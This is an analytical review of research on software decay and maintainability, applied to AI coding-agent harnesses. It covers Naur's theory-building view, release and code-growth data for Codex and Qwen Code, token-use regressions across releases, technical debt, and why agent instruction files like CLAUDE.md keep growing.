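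Real programs may provide few cases where complexity varies separately from size. In the telephone system they studied, Eick and colleagues found that most standard complexity measures were almost perfectly correlated with the number of lines, so they treated size and complexity as effectively the same. *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study*, from 2026, found that the length of a method, a small unit of code, correlates heavily with earlier measures of how hard code is to understand. Length may therefore have distorted earlier results. The study also found that comments tend to appear in large, complex and hard-to-read code, which doesn't imply that deleting them would make the code simpler.

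Many older findings are open to this objection. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016), a review, cites strong relationships between complexity and maintenance effort, bugs and the number of changes, but length alone could produce some of them. Other older findings were already weak. In an early study of COBOL programs that Eick and colleagues cite, complexity, modularity and the frequency of changes together explained only 12% of the variation in how often programs needed repair.

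The bank study holds up better. Banker and colleagues measured distant jumps as a share of all statements, so a long module didn't score badly just for being long. Procedure length had almost no correlation with module length, and both still predicted cost after the researchers adjusted for project size.

Size may itself be one reason software becomes harder to change. If a program has grown from 10,000 lines to 100,000, a programmer may take longer to find the right place for a change because there is more code to search. In that case, a study that adjusts for size removes part of the effect it was meant to find. Still, a complicated measure of complexity isn't worth much unless it predicts something that a line count doesn't.

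### What the programmers know and the text leaves out

None of these measures captures what people know about a program. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that this knowledge is the main thing programmers produce and that the code is secondary.

His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Programmers in group A had written a compiler that worked very well, and group B wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and a contract that let them ask group A for advice.

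Group B drew up plans for the extensions and showed them to group A. In several major cases, the plans ignored features of the compiler that already provided what group B needed, though the documentation discussed them at length. Group B instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity. Group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

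Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the compiler's original structure was still visible, but many kinds of additions had made that structure useless.

Naur said group A had a "theory" of the program, a term he borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory in this sense can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur thought a programmer's theory went beyond the documents in three ways. The programmer can explain how each part of the program relates to something in the world, say why each part is as it is, and see how best to change the program to meet a new demand.

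Naur argued that to fit a new demand into a program well, a programmer has to notice how the demand resembles something the program already does. He compared this to recognising faces or tunes, which people can do without being able to state the criteria. If he was right, no documents could fully replace the people who understand the program.

Naur went on to say that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice its death only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A project's "truck factor" is the number of people who would have to leave before the rest could no longer maintain it. If Naur was right, a team could lose that many people and not realize it can no longer maintain the program until someone requests a difficult change.

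The compiler story is a good illustration, but it doesn't prove that documents must fail. Parnas thought they usually fail because programmers neglect them, leaving them incomplete, badly organised and out of date. He believed that precise, mathematical documentation could do much better, though never perfectly. He once asked an undergraduate to document a program that no longer worked and whose author had left the country. The student had to examine every routine carefully, and after he suggested some changes the program worked again.

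Naur could reply that the student had built a new theory of the program, which is how he thought a dead program could be revived. The practical disagreement is then about how much work this takes. Rebuilding the understanding may be easy for a small program with one missing author but impractical for a system that thousands of people have changed.

Developers seem to spend a lot of time on this kind of rebuilding. In *Maintaining mental models*, LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006) conducted two surveys and eleven interviews about developers' work habits. They found that many problems arose because developers had to work hard to recover unwritten knowledge by exploring the code and interrupting teammates. The developers then kept this knowledge only in their memories, so the next person with the same question might have to start again.

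*Measuring program comprehension* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2018) found that professional developers spent about 58% of their time, on average, understanding programs. The study followed them at work and included their use of web browsers and documents. Earlier studies had put the figure at up to half, but most were small or took place in controlled settings, and they looked only at activity in code editors.

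The figure shows that understanding is a large part of the work of changing software, so anything that makes a program harder to understand could make it much harder to change. But the figure is an average across developers and doesn't show that the share rises as a program ages, since people also have to read new code before they can change it.

Some evidence suggests that familiarity with a program helps less than Naur's argument might imply. Jørgensen and Sjøberg interviewed 54 maintainers at a Norwegian company, who had worked on their software for an average of 3.4 years. According to the Information Technology Research Institute, experience reduced the number of unexpected major problems only up to a point. Neither general experience nor experience with the particular program made maintainers much better at predicting problems, and a formula with a single variable predicted them better.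 Managers may have given the hardest tasks to the most experienced people, which would hide some of the benefit of experience. A programmer could also be bad at predicting problems but still be good at finding the right place for a change, which is what group A did.

### What carries over to agents

The harness is ordinary software, so most of these findings should apply to it in some form, but the exact numbers won't. The best procedure length at a bank in the 1980s depended on COBOL, and the rate at which old changes stopped mattering came from one telephone system. Both the bank's projects and a controlled experiment support the broader result that badly divided code takes more effort to change. That result also agrees with what Stevens and colleagues said about coupling.

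The link between repeated change and faults probably holds for agentic systems too, because it appeared in more than one software system and doesn't depend on a particular programming language. Agent developers therefore have reason to look for faults first in the parts they have changed most in recent months, rather than in the oldest or longest parts.

The loss of design knowledge may carry over to agentic AI systems best of all, because it concerns people rather than code. A new employee who reads the retailer's 36 additions without knowing the reasons for them is in much the same position as group B.

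An agent can decay even if its developers leave it alone, because its vendor may update the model. Eick and colleagues treated decay as the result of earlier changes to the software, so a system that nobody changed would not decay. Decay caused by a model update is closer to what Parnas called "lack of movement" than to "ignorant surgery", but it can arrive within weeks instead of decades. The developers then have to change the agent just to keep it working, and each change may damage its structure.

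The evidence is too weak to assume that changes to an agent must take steadily more work. Even the telephone study, with its unusually detailed records, didn't compare the hours needed for similar work in early and late years. Agent developers could record those hours and any regressions from the beginning, and check whether anything predicts them better than the length of the agent's instructions does.

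## Is the code around the model growing and getting harder to change?

Several coding agents have public source code, so researchers can count its lines, date its changes and run old versions. In some of these agents, the code around the model is growing very quickly, but it is much less clear that it is becoming harder to change.

### How often new versions come out

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-source harnesses with two established programming tools, VS Code (Microsoft's code editor) and GitHub CLI (which lets programmers use the code-sharing site GitHub from a command line). The comparison covers March 2025 to February 2026, and all five harnesses first came out between April and November 2025.

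| Project | Releases per week | Commits per day | Commits per release | Reported issues closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 18.0 | 34.2 | 13.3 | 54% |
| Codex | 12.4 | 13.0 | 7.4 | 78% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.3 | 21.0 | 14.3 | 82% |
| Qwen Code | 10.0 | 19.9 | 13.8 | 57% |
| OpenHands CLI | 1.5 | 2.8 | 13.4 | 69% |
| VS Code | 0.8 | 47.9 | 421.4 | 89% |
| GitHub CLI | 0.6 | 4.8 | 52.2 | 82% |

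Part of the large gap in release rates comes from how teams group commits into releases. VS Code's programmers made more commits a day than any of the harness teams but put many more into each release. The release counts also seem to include automatic builds. Qwen Code had 288 releases in this period, but Ben Sghaier and colleagues found fewer than 50 after excluding nightly and pre-release versions. That is about one and a half a week, or roughly twice VS Code's rate.

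Frequent releases still matter to users, because most of these harnesses update themselves or prompt them to upgrade. Someone who uses an agent every day may be running a different version of the harness on Friday than on Monday.

Unresolved problems also piled up. OpenCode went from no open issues to nearly 4,000 in under a year, and users opened 3,103 in January 2026. Gemini CLI's backlog levelled off at about 1,800, and its developers closed about the same share of issues as GitHub CLI's did. A backlog partly reflects how popular a project is and how strictly its maintainers sort reports. For example, VS Code's maintainers and their bots closed 5,951 issues in one month of end-of-year tidying, which presumably changed little of the code.

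### Ninety days of growth

The eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied range in size from a minimal agent of about 100 lines, in a repository of about 5,000 lines, to Codex, which has about 1.1 million.

Barbaste and colleagues examined eight of these systems in April 2026, kept copies, and compared them with the new versions in July. In those ninety days, Codex grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million, and from 89 packages to 126. Mistral Vibe, the coding agent from the French company Mistral, grew from 35,600 lines to 63,000.

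Codex therefore gained about 5,500 lines a day, compared with about 1,100 a day for the Linux kernel in January 2000. The comparison is rough because the Linux figure leaves out comments and blank lines, and Barbaste and colleagues describe their own counts as approximate.

Their comparison gives line counts for only these two systems, so it doesn't show how fast a typical harness grows. Aider, one of the earliest coding agents, received just 18 commits in the same period because its community was maintaining it rather than developing it. The OpenHands team reorganised their agent into packages that other programs can import. Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's source, so the researchers used a copy that had circulated in March 2026 and had no later version to compare it with.

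Much of Codex's new code added features around the loop: memory that lasts between sessions, a model that reviews permission requests, a plugin marketplace, and voice. Some of the growth came from competition. In April, two of the four harnesses made by model vendors had a mode in which the agent plans without editing anything, and by July all four did. Codex's developers adopted Claude Code's names for hooks and wrote a tool that imports saved sessions from Claude Code. Once one harness has a popular feature, users of the others come to expect it, which is roughly what Lehman meant by continuing growth.

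About three-fifths of OpenCode's source, excluding tests, consists of its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and similar clients. This code may not make the rest much harder to change, since these clients may resemble the device drivers in Linux, which were mostly independent of one another. Barbaste and colleagues did not measure how strongly the parts depend on each other, which would be necessary to find out.

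### Thirty-five releases with the same model

When an agent seems to get worse, users tend to blame the model. To separate the harness's effect from the model's, Ben Sghaier and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the harness. They ran 35 successive releases of Alibaba's coding agent, Qwen Code, from v0.0.10 to v0.10.3, with the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B. They hosted this open-weight model on their own server, so no vendor could update it during the study.

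Each release attempted the same 50 tasks twice, with a limit of ten minutes per attempt, for a total of 3,500 attempts across all releases. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and matched its mix of difficulty, with 20 easy tasks, 25 medium ones and 5 hard ones.

The resolve rate, the share of tasks for which the agent's code change passed all the tests, averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend. It ranged from 23% to 39%, and one of the best results came from v0.0.14, among the earliest releases tested. But token use rose from an average of about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest.

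Chance could explain much of the movement in the resolve rate. When the researchers ran the same release twice, about 12% of the tasks came out differently. If those differences are independent, about one in twenty comparisons between two equally good releases would show a gap of 7 points or more. Ben Sghaier and colleagues go too far when they say the agreement between runs guarantees that the fluctuations came from real changes.

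The absence of a trend is more convincing than any single change between releases because it draws on all 35 of them. But the correlation between release order and resolve rate was slightly positive, at 0.21, and the data could have missed a modest improvement. Liu and Han (2026) estimate in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that comparing two harnesses on 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

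The rise in token use is too large and too consistent to be chance, but it was not steady:

| Release | Tokens per task |
|---|---|
| First nine releases (average) | 391,000 |
| v0.1.4 | 217,000 |
| v0.1.5 | 330,000 |
| v0.2.3 | 259,000 |
| v0.3.0 | 600,000 |
| Latest releases | 668,000 |

Token use fell by almost half and then more than doubled in a single release. This looks more like the result of a few changes with large effects than slow accumulation. Similarly, most of the measured change in the telephone system's module clusters happened in one year.

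Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced the roughly 70% increase in tokens to an opening prompt about 8% longer and conversations with about 18% more turns. These effects compound because the harness resends the whole conversation at every turn, but they don't seem large enough to explain the full increase. In a run of about ten turns, 18% more turns would raise the tokens used to resend the history by about 40%, and those used for the longer opening prompt by about 27%. Individual turns probably got longer too, perhaps because tools returned more text, or else a few very long runs pulled up the average.

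None of this directly measures how hard Qwen Code is to change. Tokens are a cost of running the program, and that cost can rise while the code stays easy to modify. The researchers recorded how long changes took to merge in each release, but they used this to look for predictors of quality and don't report whether that time rose.

They also observed that the resolve rate varied most between the early releases and settled into a narrower range after about v0.3.0, with occasional drops. If changes had been getting riskier, we would expect more variation in the later releases. The data are so noisy, though, that this is only weak evidence against increasing risk.

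### A regression that passed every test

Qwen Code v0.1.5 came out one day after v0.1.4. Both releases resolved 26% of the tasks, but v0.1.5 used 52% more tokens and made 10.6 tool calls per task, up from 7.3.

The release combined six sets of changes, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues single out two that affected how the agent behaved. One, titled "Simplify and Improve Search Tools", rewrote the tools that search a project's files. The other changed how the harness presents tool results to the model. Together they added 1,629 lines and deleted 1,383, so a measure of code size would show growth of only 246 lines.

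The researchers did not undo each change separately and rerun the tasks, so they can't say which one was responsible or whether both were needed. A change to a tool could have this effect even if the new version is correct and tidier. Suppose a search tool used to return ten matching lines with some surrounding code, and a new version returns only file names. The model now has to open the files one by one, and each time the harness resends everything the model has read so far.

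An ordinary software test would not catch this, because it checks that the search tool finds the right files, which it does. Qwen Code had more than 300 automated tests. The changes in v0.1.5 passed all of them, as did those in v0.3.0, where token use rose by 131%. None of the tests ran the agent on a representative set of tasks or set a limit on its token use.

The likely reason is the time and computation required. An evaluation like the one Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran takes 100 attempts, or up to 17 hours if a machine runs them one after another, and Qwen Code's developers were making about 20 commits a day. They could test once per release instead, or use fewer tasks. A small test would probably catch an increase in token use as large as these, but would often miss a drop of a few points in the resolve rate.

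This is the best evidence so far that agents are hard to change *safely*. A developer can edit the search tool, see every test pass and still not know what the edit did to the agent. But the same would have been true of the first version of Qwen Code, so this evidence doesn't show that the problem gets worse as the harness grows.

### Where changes seem riskiest

Ben Sghaier and colleagues also divided the harness into ten components and looked for links between changes to each component and changes in quality. They identified two as high-risk. The *LLM provider* component turns requests into the format a model requires and interprets its replies. *Context management* determines how much of the conversation to keep and how to compress it. They found changes to security and to the parts that support extensions were safer.

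This makes sense because every request passes through the two risky components. A fault in a plugin affects only the people who use it, while a small change to how the harness converts the model's tool calls can affect every task. Stevens and colleagues warned about data shared by many modules for much the same reason. In v0.5.0, one of the paper's examples, the resolve rate fell after developers added 346 lines to the provider component. The paper gives two resolve rates for that release, 27% and 32.5%, so the size of the drop is unclear.

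The statistical evidence is weaker than the explanation. The researchers considered ten components, nine measures of change and three measures of quality, or 270 combinations. They analyzed them once for the releases themselves and once for the differences between successive releases. About 13 of 270 unrelated combinations would pass the usual test of significance by chance, but the paper lists only five significant results in one analysis and six in the other.

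Developers didn't change every component in every release, so many combinations may have been impossible to test. The paper reports correcting for the number of tests, but its printed p-values match uncorrected ones. The strongest of these correlations, 0.490 across 35 releases, has an uncorrected p-value of 0.003, the same value the table gives. The ranking of components is best treated as a reasonable guess that needs testing on another harness.

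### Shortcuts that developers admit to

Programmers sometimes leave comments that admit to a shortcut, such as "TODO: fix this properly". Researchers call this *self-admitted technical debt*. It is easy to count, but the count misses every shortcut that nobody wrote down. Researchers have studied it in software built on language models, but apparently not yet in agents specifically.

*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared 159 language-model projects with 159 older machine-learning projects and 159 that used no machine learning. An automatic classifier marked 3.95% of the comments in the language-model projects as admitting technical debt, against 4.10% in the machine-learning projects and 3.23% in the others. On this measure, software built on language models does not have an unusual amount of technical debt.

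However, when the researchers checked 377 of the classifier's marked comments from language-model projects by hand, they found that 44% admitted no debt. If that rate holds for all the marked comments from these projects, their true share is closer to 2.2%. They report no similar check for the other two groups, so even the order of the three could be wrong.

Developers in language-model projects removed about half of the technical debt they had admitted in code comments, but they removed the first such comment in a file only 4.2% of the time. Early shortcuts apparently tend to stay. The rate was also 4.2% in projects without machine learning, so this seems to be a habit of programmers generally.

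Selvanayagam and colleagues also report that language-model projects went a median of 492 days before their first admitted debt, against 204 days for machine-learning projects. These timings may be unreliable. The researchers selected projects developed since November 2022 and finished collecting data in early November 2025, only about 1,100 days later, yet they report a median of 1,144 days before the first debt in an individual file.

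The most useful finding for agents may be the kinds of technical debt the comments describe. Of the 143 comments that could be classified, 11.2% marked a change postponed until someone else updated a library, and another 6.3% marked a workaround for something missing or broken in a model or its supporting software. One read "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3". Debt of this kind is what Brooks called accidental complexity.

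In an earlier study, *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do (2025) used Python files collected in January 2024, before most of today's harnesses existed. They classed 1.77% of comments as admitted debt. In a sample of 998 of these, prompts were the largest source specific to language models, at 6.6%. The two studies used different classifiers and cleaned the comments differently, so the lower overall share in *PromptDebt* doesn't mean that debt has grown since 2024.

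Shany, Sridhar and Vaidhyanathan (2026) have so far published only a registered plan, *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks*, with no results. They intend to count admitted debt in five frameworks (libraries for building agents) and compare it with the energy the frameworks use. They will do this for two versions of each framework, released at least three to four months apart, which could show whether debt is increasing. The results may not reveal much about the harnesses discussed here, because Barbaste and colleagues found that none of their eleven systems used a general-purpose framework to run its agent.

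### Was the added code worth having?

Much of the development in the Qwen Code study had goals other than fixing more bugs, so SWE-bench results alone can't show what those months of work achieved. The largest single change added 14,550 lines, mainly to let other programs exchange data with Qwen Code as it ran. Another added 4,740 lines so that people could use it in different languages, which may matter more to someone who can't read English than anything else in the release.

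The same goes for safety and recovery. A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can do to the user's computer, and according to Barbaste and colleagues it is among the parts of a harness that need the most code. The benchmark runs each task in a disposable container, so an agent that deletes the wrong folder does no harm.

The evidence is mixed even for fixing bugs. Releases in which new features made up more of the changes tended to have higher resolve rates (a correlation of 0.44) and higher token use. The correlation with resolve rate is one of many the researchers tested, so it needs the same caution as the findings about components, but it fits poorly with the idea that added features were useless.

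The ten-minute limit may have hidden some improvement, because later releases took more turns and so may have run out of time more often. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, stopped agents after twenty minutes and then tested whatever code they had written. Of 81 runs stopped this way, 22 had already produced a correct solution. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that Qwen Code produced a code change in 52% to 94% of tasks, depending on the release. It would help to know how many of the attempts without a code change had run out of time.

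Another limitation is the model, Qwen3-Next-80B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token and resolved less than a third of the tasks. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger and newer model, in three harnesses, and it passed at least 93% of the 391 SWE-bench tasks that all three completed. A stronger model might ignore clutter that confuses a weaker one, or make better use of the tools developers add.

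The comparisons with newer models do support the main result. Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and a minimal harness, and no harness was consistently best. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and the minimal harness across four models was 0.2 points. On the hardest 45 tasks, switching harness changed about 13% of outcomes, the same share that changed when the researchers reran the same harness. Although these comparisons are between different harnesses rather than old and new versions of one, they suggest that the flat resolve rate is not specific to Qwen Code or its model.

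There were exceptions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses, apparently because it did not continue replies cut off by the output limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than the minimal harness on the hardest tasks. Code that helps one model can hurt the performance of another, which is awkward for developers who let users choose the model.

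A harness's effect may also depend on the kind of work. Arjmandi ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own harness and in a neutral one, and found almost no difference on average. But Anthropic's harness did 9 points worse on tasks from private company code and 24 points better on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data and had only 19 contest problems, so the pattern may not hold up. Still, a harness that makes no difference on average for one kind of task could easily help with another.

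The extra tokens are harder to justify because users pay for them on every task, including tasks that need none of the new features. Qwen Code's later releases were probably better in ways the benchmark didn't measure, but for someone who only wanted this model to fix bugs, they cost more and performed about the same.

### Which of Lehman's laws fit

These projects fit the law of continuing change well, and those still under active development also fit the law of continuing growth. Their developers keep adapting them to new models and copying rivals' features, and the line counts for Codex and Mistral Vibe are rising fast. Aider may become a test of what happens when that work slows down.

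The law of increasing complexity remains untested here. Ben Sghaier and colleagues say the complexity of Qwen Code's harness increased steadily and connect this with Lehman's work, but they support this with no series of line counts or complexity scores. They measured the cost of running the agent instead. They also deliberately kept the model and the tasks the same, so their study can't really test the law of declining quality, which concerns programs that aren't adapted as the world around them changes.

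The number of releases from most of the harnesses grew roughly linearly, which is consistent with the law of constant work rate. This is weak evidence for the law, because automated nightly builds would produce the same pattern however much work the programmers did.

The five harnesses in the release comparison are all less than two years old, and the data cover ten months at most. OS/360 and the telephone system were more than ten years old when researchers studied them. Harness developers have made many changes in a short time, so any damage that comes from change itself could appear early. The loss of understanding that Naur described is likely to take longer, because it happens when the people who designed a program leave.

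## Why do the instructions given to agents keep growing?

Every agent includes instructions written in plain prose, and anyone who can edit the file can add a sentence. For a coding agent, the vendor writes the general instructions and tool definitions, and each project's maintainers write the context file. Both have mostly grown, but vendors have removed nearly as much instruction text as they added, while maintainers seldom remove much unless they discard most of the file at once.

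### What five coding agents send to their models

Users rarely see an agent's instruction stack. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured it by installing successive releases of five coding agents in an empty sandbox, giving each release the same short prompt, and recording the first request it sent to its main model. This succeeded for 1,886 of 1,911 releases, the latest from August 2026.

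| Agent | First release | Latest request compared with the earliest | Tool definitions' share of the latest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | April 2025 | 7.8 times as long | 40.5% |
| Qwen Code | July 2025 | 4.5 times as long | 72.3% |
| Claude Code | February 2025 | 2.3 times as long | 77.4% |
| Gemini CLI | June 2025 | 1.4 times as long | 18.9% |
| OpenCode | June 2025 | almost a quarter shorter | 63.2% |

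The latest requests ranged from about 29,000 characters in OpenCode to 125,000 in Qwen Code. The user's 21-character prompt made up less than 0.1% of each.

In Claude Code and Qwen Code, tool definitions grew the most. Qwen Code's went from about 9,000 characters to 90,000, and a single release, 0.21.2, added 65,000. These definitions contain a lot of instructions for the model. The description of Claude Code's Workflow tool, which coordinates several agents, is longer than all of the agent's instruction text outside the tool definitions. The model is meant to use the tool only when the user explicitly asks, but the harness sends the description even with requests that have nothing to do with coordinating agents.

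Between releases, the developers of the five agents added 306,000 characters of instruction text outside the tool definitions and removed 264,000. They rewrote far more than the net growth of 42,000 characters suggests. For example, Claude Code's policy on code comments changed five times. For 186 releases it included the line "DO NOT ADD ***ANY*** COMMENTS unless asked", and later versions ask the model to match the comment density of the surrounding code.

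Most releases did not change the stack. In each agent, five to ten releases accounted for half of all the characters developers edited. Token use in Qwen Code also changed in a few large jumps.

The largest cut lasted one day. Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool, which let the model look up the other tools when it needed them. The first request shrank from 77,601 characters to 20,380, but version 2.1.70 restored the definitions. The earliest release sent roughly 32,000 characters, so if the data had ended with 2.1.69, Claude Code's instructions would have appeared to shrink by more than a third. The growth factors in the table also depend on which release came last. Paixão and colleagues recorded only the first request, so their measurements omit text that an agent loads later.

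### What the developers wrote down

Claude Code's development history is private, but the other four are open source. Paixão and colleagues traced changes in those four agents' stacks to 496 units of work, most of them pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers review.

Of these, 48% explained why the instructions had changed. Another 42% gave a reason only for the accompanying code change, such as a new feature, and 10% gave no reason.

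Of the 444 units with a stated reason, 150 were meant to correct or steer the model's behaviour and 127 supported a new capability. In Brooks's terms, text that describes a new tool is at least partly essential, while text that corrects a model's habit is more likely to be accidental. Developers nearly always explained changes that corrected behaviour, which should make those changes easier to review later. They usually recorded no reason for the wording when the instructions changed as a side effect of other work.

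Only 13 units cited safety or security. Twenty-four units changed the rules on permissions and risky operations and gave a reason. Two of those cited safety, and 13 cited the model's behaviour. A later developer who wanted to shorten those rules would often find no record of a safety reason for them.

### Following one instruction at a time

Context files change in smaller steps. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 of them and found that the median commit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while median deletions were under 15 words for every type of file. The researchers also read 100 commits made after a file was created, and found that 66 added instructions and 19 removed some.

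In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) drew 1,867 repositories from the same list and traced each instruction from the commit that added it to the commit, if any, that removed it. This produced 247,694 instruction lifetimes. On average, files peaked at 226% more instructions than they had in their first version. Excluding wholesale rewrites, files gained a net 4.7 instructions per commit.

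A minority of fast-growing files pulls that average up. The appendix gives a median growth ratio of 1.193 for files with more than one version, so a typical file apparently grew by only about a fifth rather than tripling. About 64% of the repositories gained instructions over their history and 27% lost some. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025), an earlier study of AGENTS.md files, found no clear pattern in when or how often they changed.

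About 125,000 of the instructions eventually disappeared, 67% of them in rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as commits that remove at least three quarters of a file's instructions. Maintainers deleted only about 40,000 in smaller edits. They were also less likely to delete an instruction the longer it had been in the file.

### A model of forgotten reasons

Chakrabarti attributes the growth to people losing track of why they wrote an instruction, much as Naur thought a program's theory is lost when its programmers leave. Adding a line is easy, but deleting one may bring back a failure nobody remembers, so a cautious maintainer leaves existing lines in place.

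To put this in mathematical terms, let *a* be an instruction's age, counted in commits to its file. The *deletion hazard* h(a) is the chance that maintainers delete the instruction at that age if it has survived so far. In the model, they delete it only if they can still recover the reason for it, which has probability ρ(a), and it turns out to be surplus, which has probability s(a). So

h(a) ≈ ρ(a) × s(a)

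Chakrabarti assumes that the same fraction of the remaining reasons is lost at each commit, so the fraction left after *a* commits is ρ(a) = e^(−ba). Fitting this to the repositories gave b = 0.222, which means half of the reasons are lost after ln 2 ÷ 0.222 ≈ 3.1 commits. The fit also gave s ≈ 0.072.

An instruction reaches age *a* only if it escapes deletion at every age up to then:

S(a) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(a))

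With the fitted values, this works out as follows:

| Age in commits | Chance of deletion at that age | Share still in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 87% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 77% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 75% |

The hazard, or the rate at which surviving instructions are removed, falls so quickly with age that its total over all ages is finite. The surviving share therefore levels off at S∞ = 0.745, so nearly three quarters of instructions would stay forever unless someone rewrote the file.

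If each commit adds A instructions, then after *t* commits the file holds whatever is left from each of them:

size = A × (S(0) + S(1) + … + S(t − 1)) ≈ A × S∞ × t

The approximation works for large *t*, when nearly every term in the sum is close to S∞. Suppose maintainers add six instructions per commit. Then about 4.5 of them (6 × 0.745) are permanent, and after 100 commits the file holds roughly 450 instructions. It keeps growing at that rate even if the project's needs never change.

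An instruction file grows without limit only if the chance of deleting an instruction falls fast enough as the instruction ages. If maintainers deleted every instruction with a constant 3% chance at each commit, the same file would level off at 6 ÷ 0.03, or 200 instructions. Both models give a little over 50 instructions after ten commits, but after 100 commits the falling chance gives about 450 and the constant chance about 190. Chakrabarti's growth figure pools 19,267 commits, or roughly a dozen per repository. Few files have been through enough commits to show directly whether they would ever stop growing.

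### Is forgetting really the cause?

Chakrabarti argues that deletion is hard because a safe audit of a file with *n* instructions could take up to 2ⁿ tests. For example, two of the retailer's rules are "confirm the customer's identity first" and "never change an address without an identity check". The staff can remove either one without harm because the other still covers address changes. But if they test each removal separately and then delete both rules, the agent may start changing addresses for strangers. Checking every combination in a file of 39 instructions, the median length in Chakrabarti's sample, would take about 550 billion tests.

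But that is a worst case. Maintainers can delete a group of instructions, watch for trouble and restore them from the file's history if needed. They can also test deleting one instruction at a time, with earlier deletions still in place, which takes 39 tests and avoids the problem with the two identity rules. Chakrabarti removed instructions one at a time to find the surplus ones in the experiments described below.

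Even 39 tests are a lot of work if each one takes many runs to detect a small effect, and none of them will show the value of a rule that matters once a year. A busy maintainer may therefore give up on deleting rules even if the difficulty isn't exponential.

A more serious problem is that the field data measure only how often people delete instructions, which is the product of ρ(a) and s(a). The hazard would also fall with age if maintainers caught the bad instructions early and the remaining ones deserved to stay. Suppose that 25.5% of new instructions are mistakes, and that at each commit maintainers find and delete 22% of the remaining mistakes. The share of instructions still in the file at ages 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 is then 94%, 87%, 82%, 77% and 75%, the same as in the table above. In this version nobody has forgotten anything, and the 74.5% that are never deleted are the good instructions.

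Chakrabarti tested a related idea, that some instructions are more fragile than others. Under the main estimation method, it fitted the data far worse than forgetting did (R² of −0.48 against 0.82). Under a second method, the gap was much smaller (0.54 against 0.66). Chakrabarti assumed in both tests that fragility varies smoothly between instructions, so the results don't rule out a simple split in fragility between mistakes and good instructions.

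People deleted instructions they had written themselves 1.33 times as often as other committers deleted them, perhaps because they remembered the reasons for them or felt freer to delete their own work. Files that contained at least one stated reason had about a third fewer rewrites than others of similar size and age. But the stated reasons may not have caused the difference, since careful maintainers may both write down reasons and look after their files.

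Most instructions seem to come without a written reason. Chakrabarti searched for phrases such as "because" and "so that" and found them in 0.9% of instructions. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, had language models label the statements in context files from popular repositories and found that 26% of directives gave a reason. Although the two studies used different repositories and definitions, Chakrabarti's figure probably greatly underestimates how often instructions include a reason, since a keyword search misses reasons phrased in other ways. Reasons that mention a particular failure seem to be rare, as only 10.8% of Zarzycki's repositories cited an incident or other evidence anywhere in their instructions.

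### Growth, rewrite and regrowth

The model leaves out rewrites, which removed two thirds of the instructions that disappeared. If we include them, about half of all the instructions in the study were gone by the end of the records. The figure of 74.5% "never deleted" applies only to the periods between rewrites.

For 52 files, Chakrabarti could follow ten commits on each side of the first rewrite. Scaled to a file with 100 instructions just before the rewrite, the median count rose from 79 to 100 over the ten commits before it, fell to 27 with the rewrite, and rose to 39 over the next ten commits. On this scale, growth slowed from 21 instructions per ten commits to 12. Chakrabarti describes growth as faster after the rewrite because the count rose by 4.8% per commit instead of 2.8%, but the 4.8% is measured against a much smaller file.

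Files start growing again, and some of the additions restate instructions that maintainers had once removed. Of the additions that did, 60% restated an instruction that a rewrite had cut. The maintainers had either deleted something they needed or added back an old mistake.

Chakrabarti also writes that prompts grow until agents stop working, but the evidence for this is poor. Developers wrote 1,018 short descriptions of their rewrites. They mentioned in 5% of them that the file was too long, and in none that it had stopped working.

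### What happened when the reasons stayed with the instructions

Chakrabarti tested the cause directly in an experiment where language models acted as maintainers, and only some of them could keep notes. The tasks came from IFEval, a benchmark of writing requests with rules that a program can check, such as "use no commas" or "write exactly four paragraphs".

Chakrabarti hid the rules and gave the maintainer model only a vague goal. In each round, a second model wrote a response using the current list of instructions, and a program checked it against two of the hidden rules. The maintainer then received complaints such as "the response's word count is off" and could add or delete instructions. It had no memory of earlier rounds, so the list was its only record of them. In one version, each instruction could carry a comment recording the failure that prompted it, the maintainer's guess at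 the hidden rule, and the guesses already ruled out. The model that wrote the responses never saw these comments.

After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, the lists without comments held an average of 6.6 instructions, compared with the 2.2 that the original requests needed, an excess of 211.3%. With comments, the excess was 1.4%. The comments made the lists much shorter but didn't make them work better. Both groups satisfied 44.0% of the hidden rules, far below the 85.6% that the original instructions achieved.

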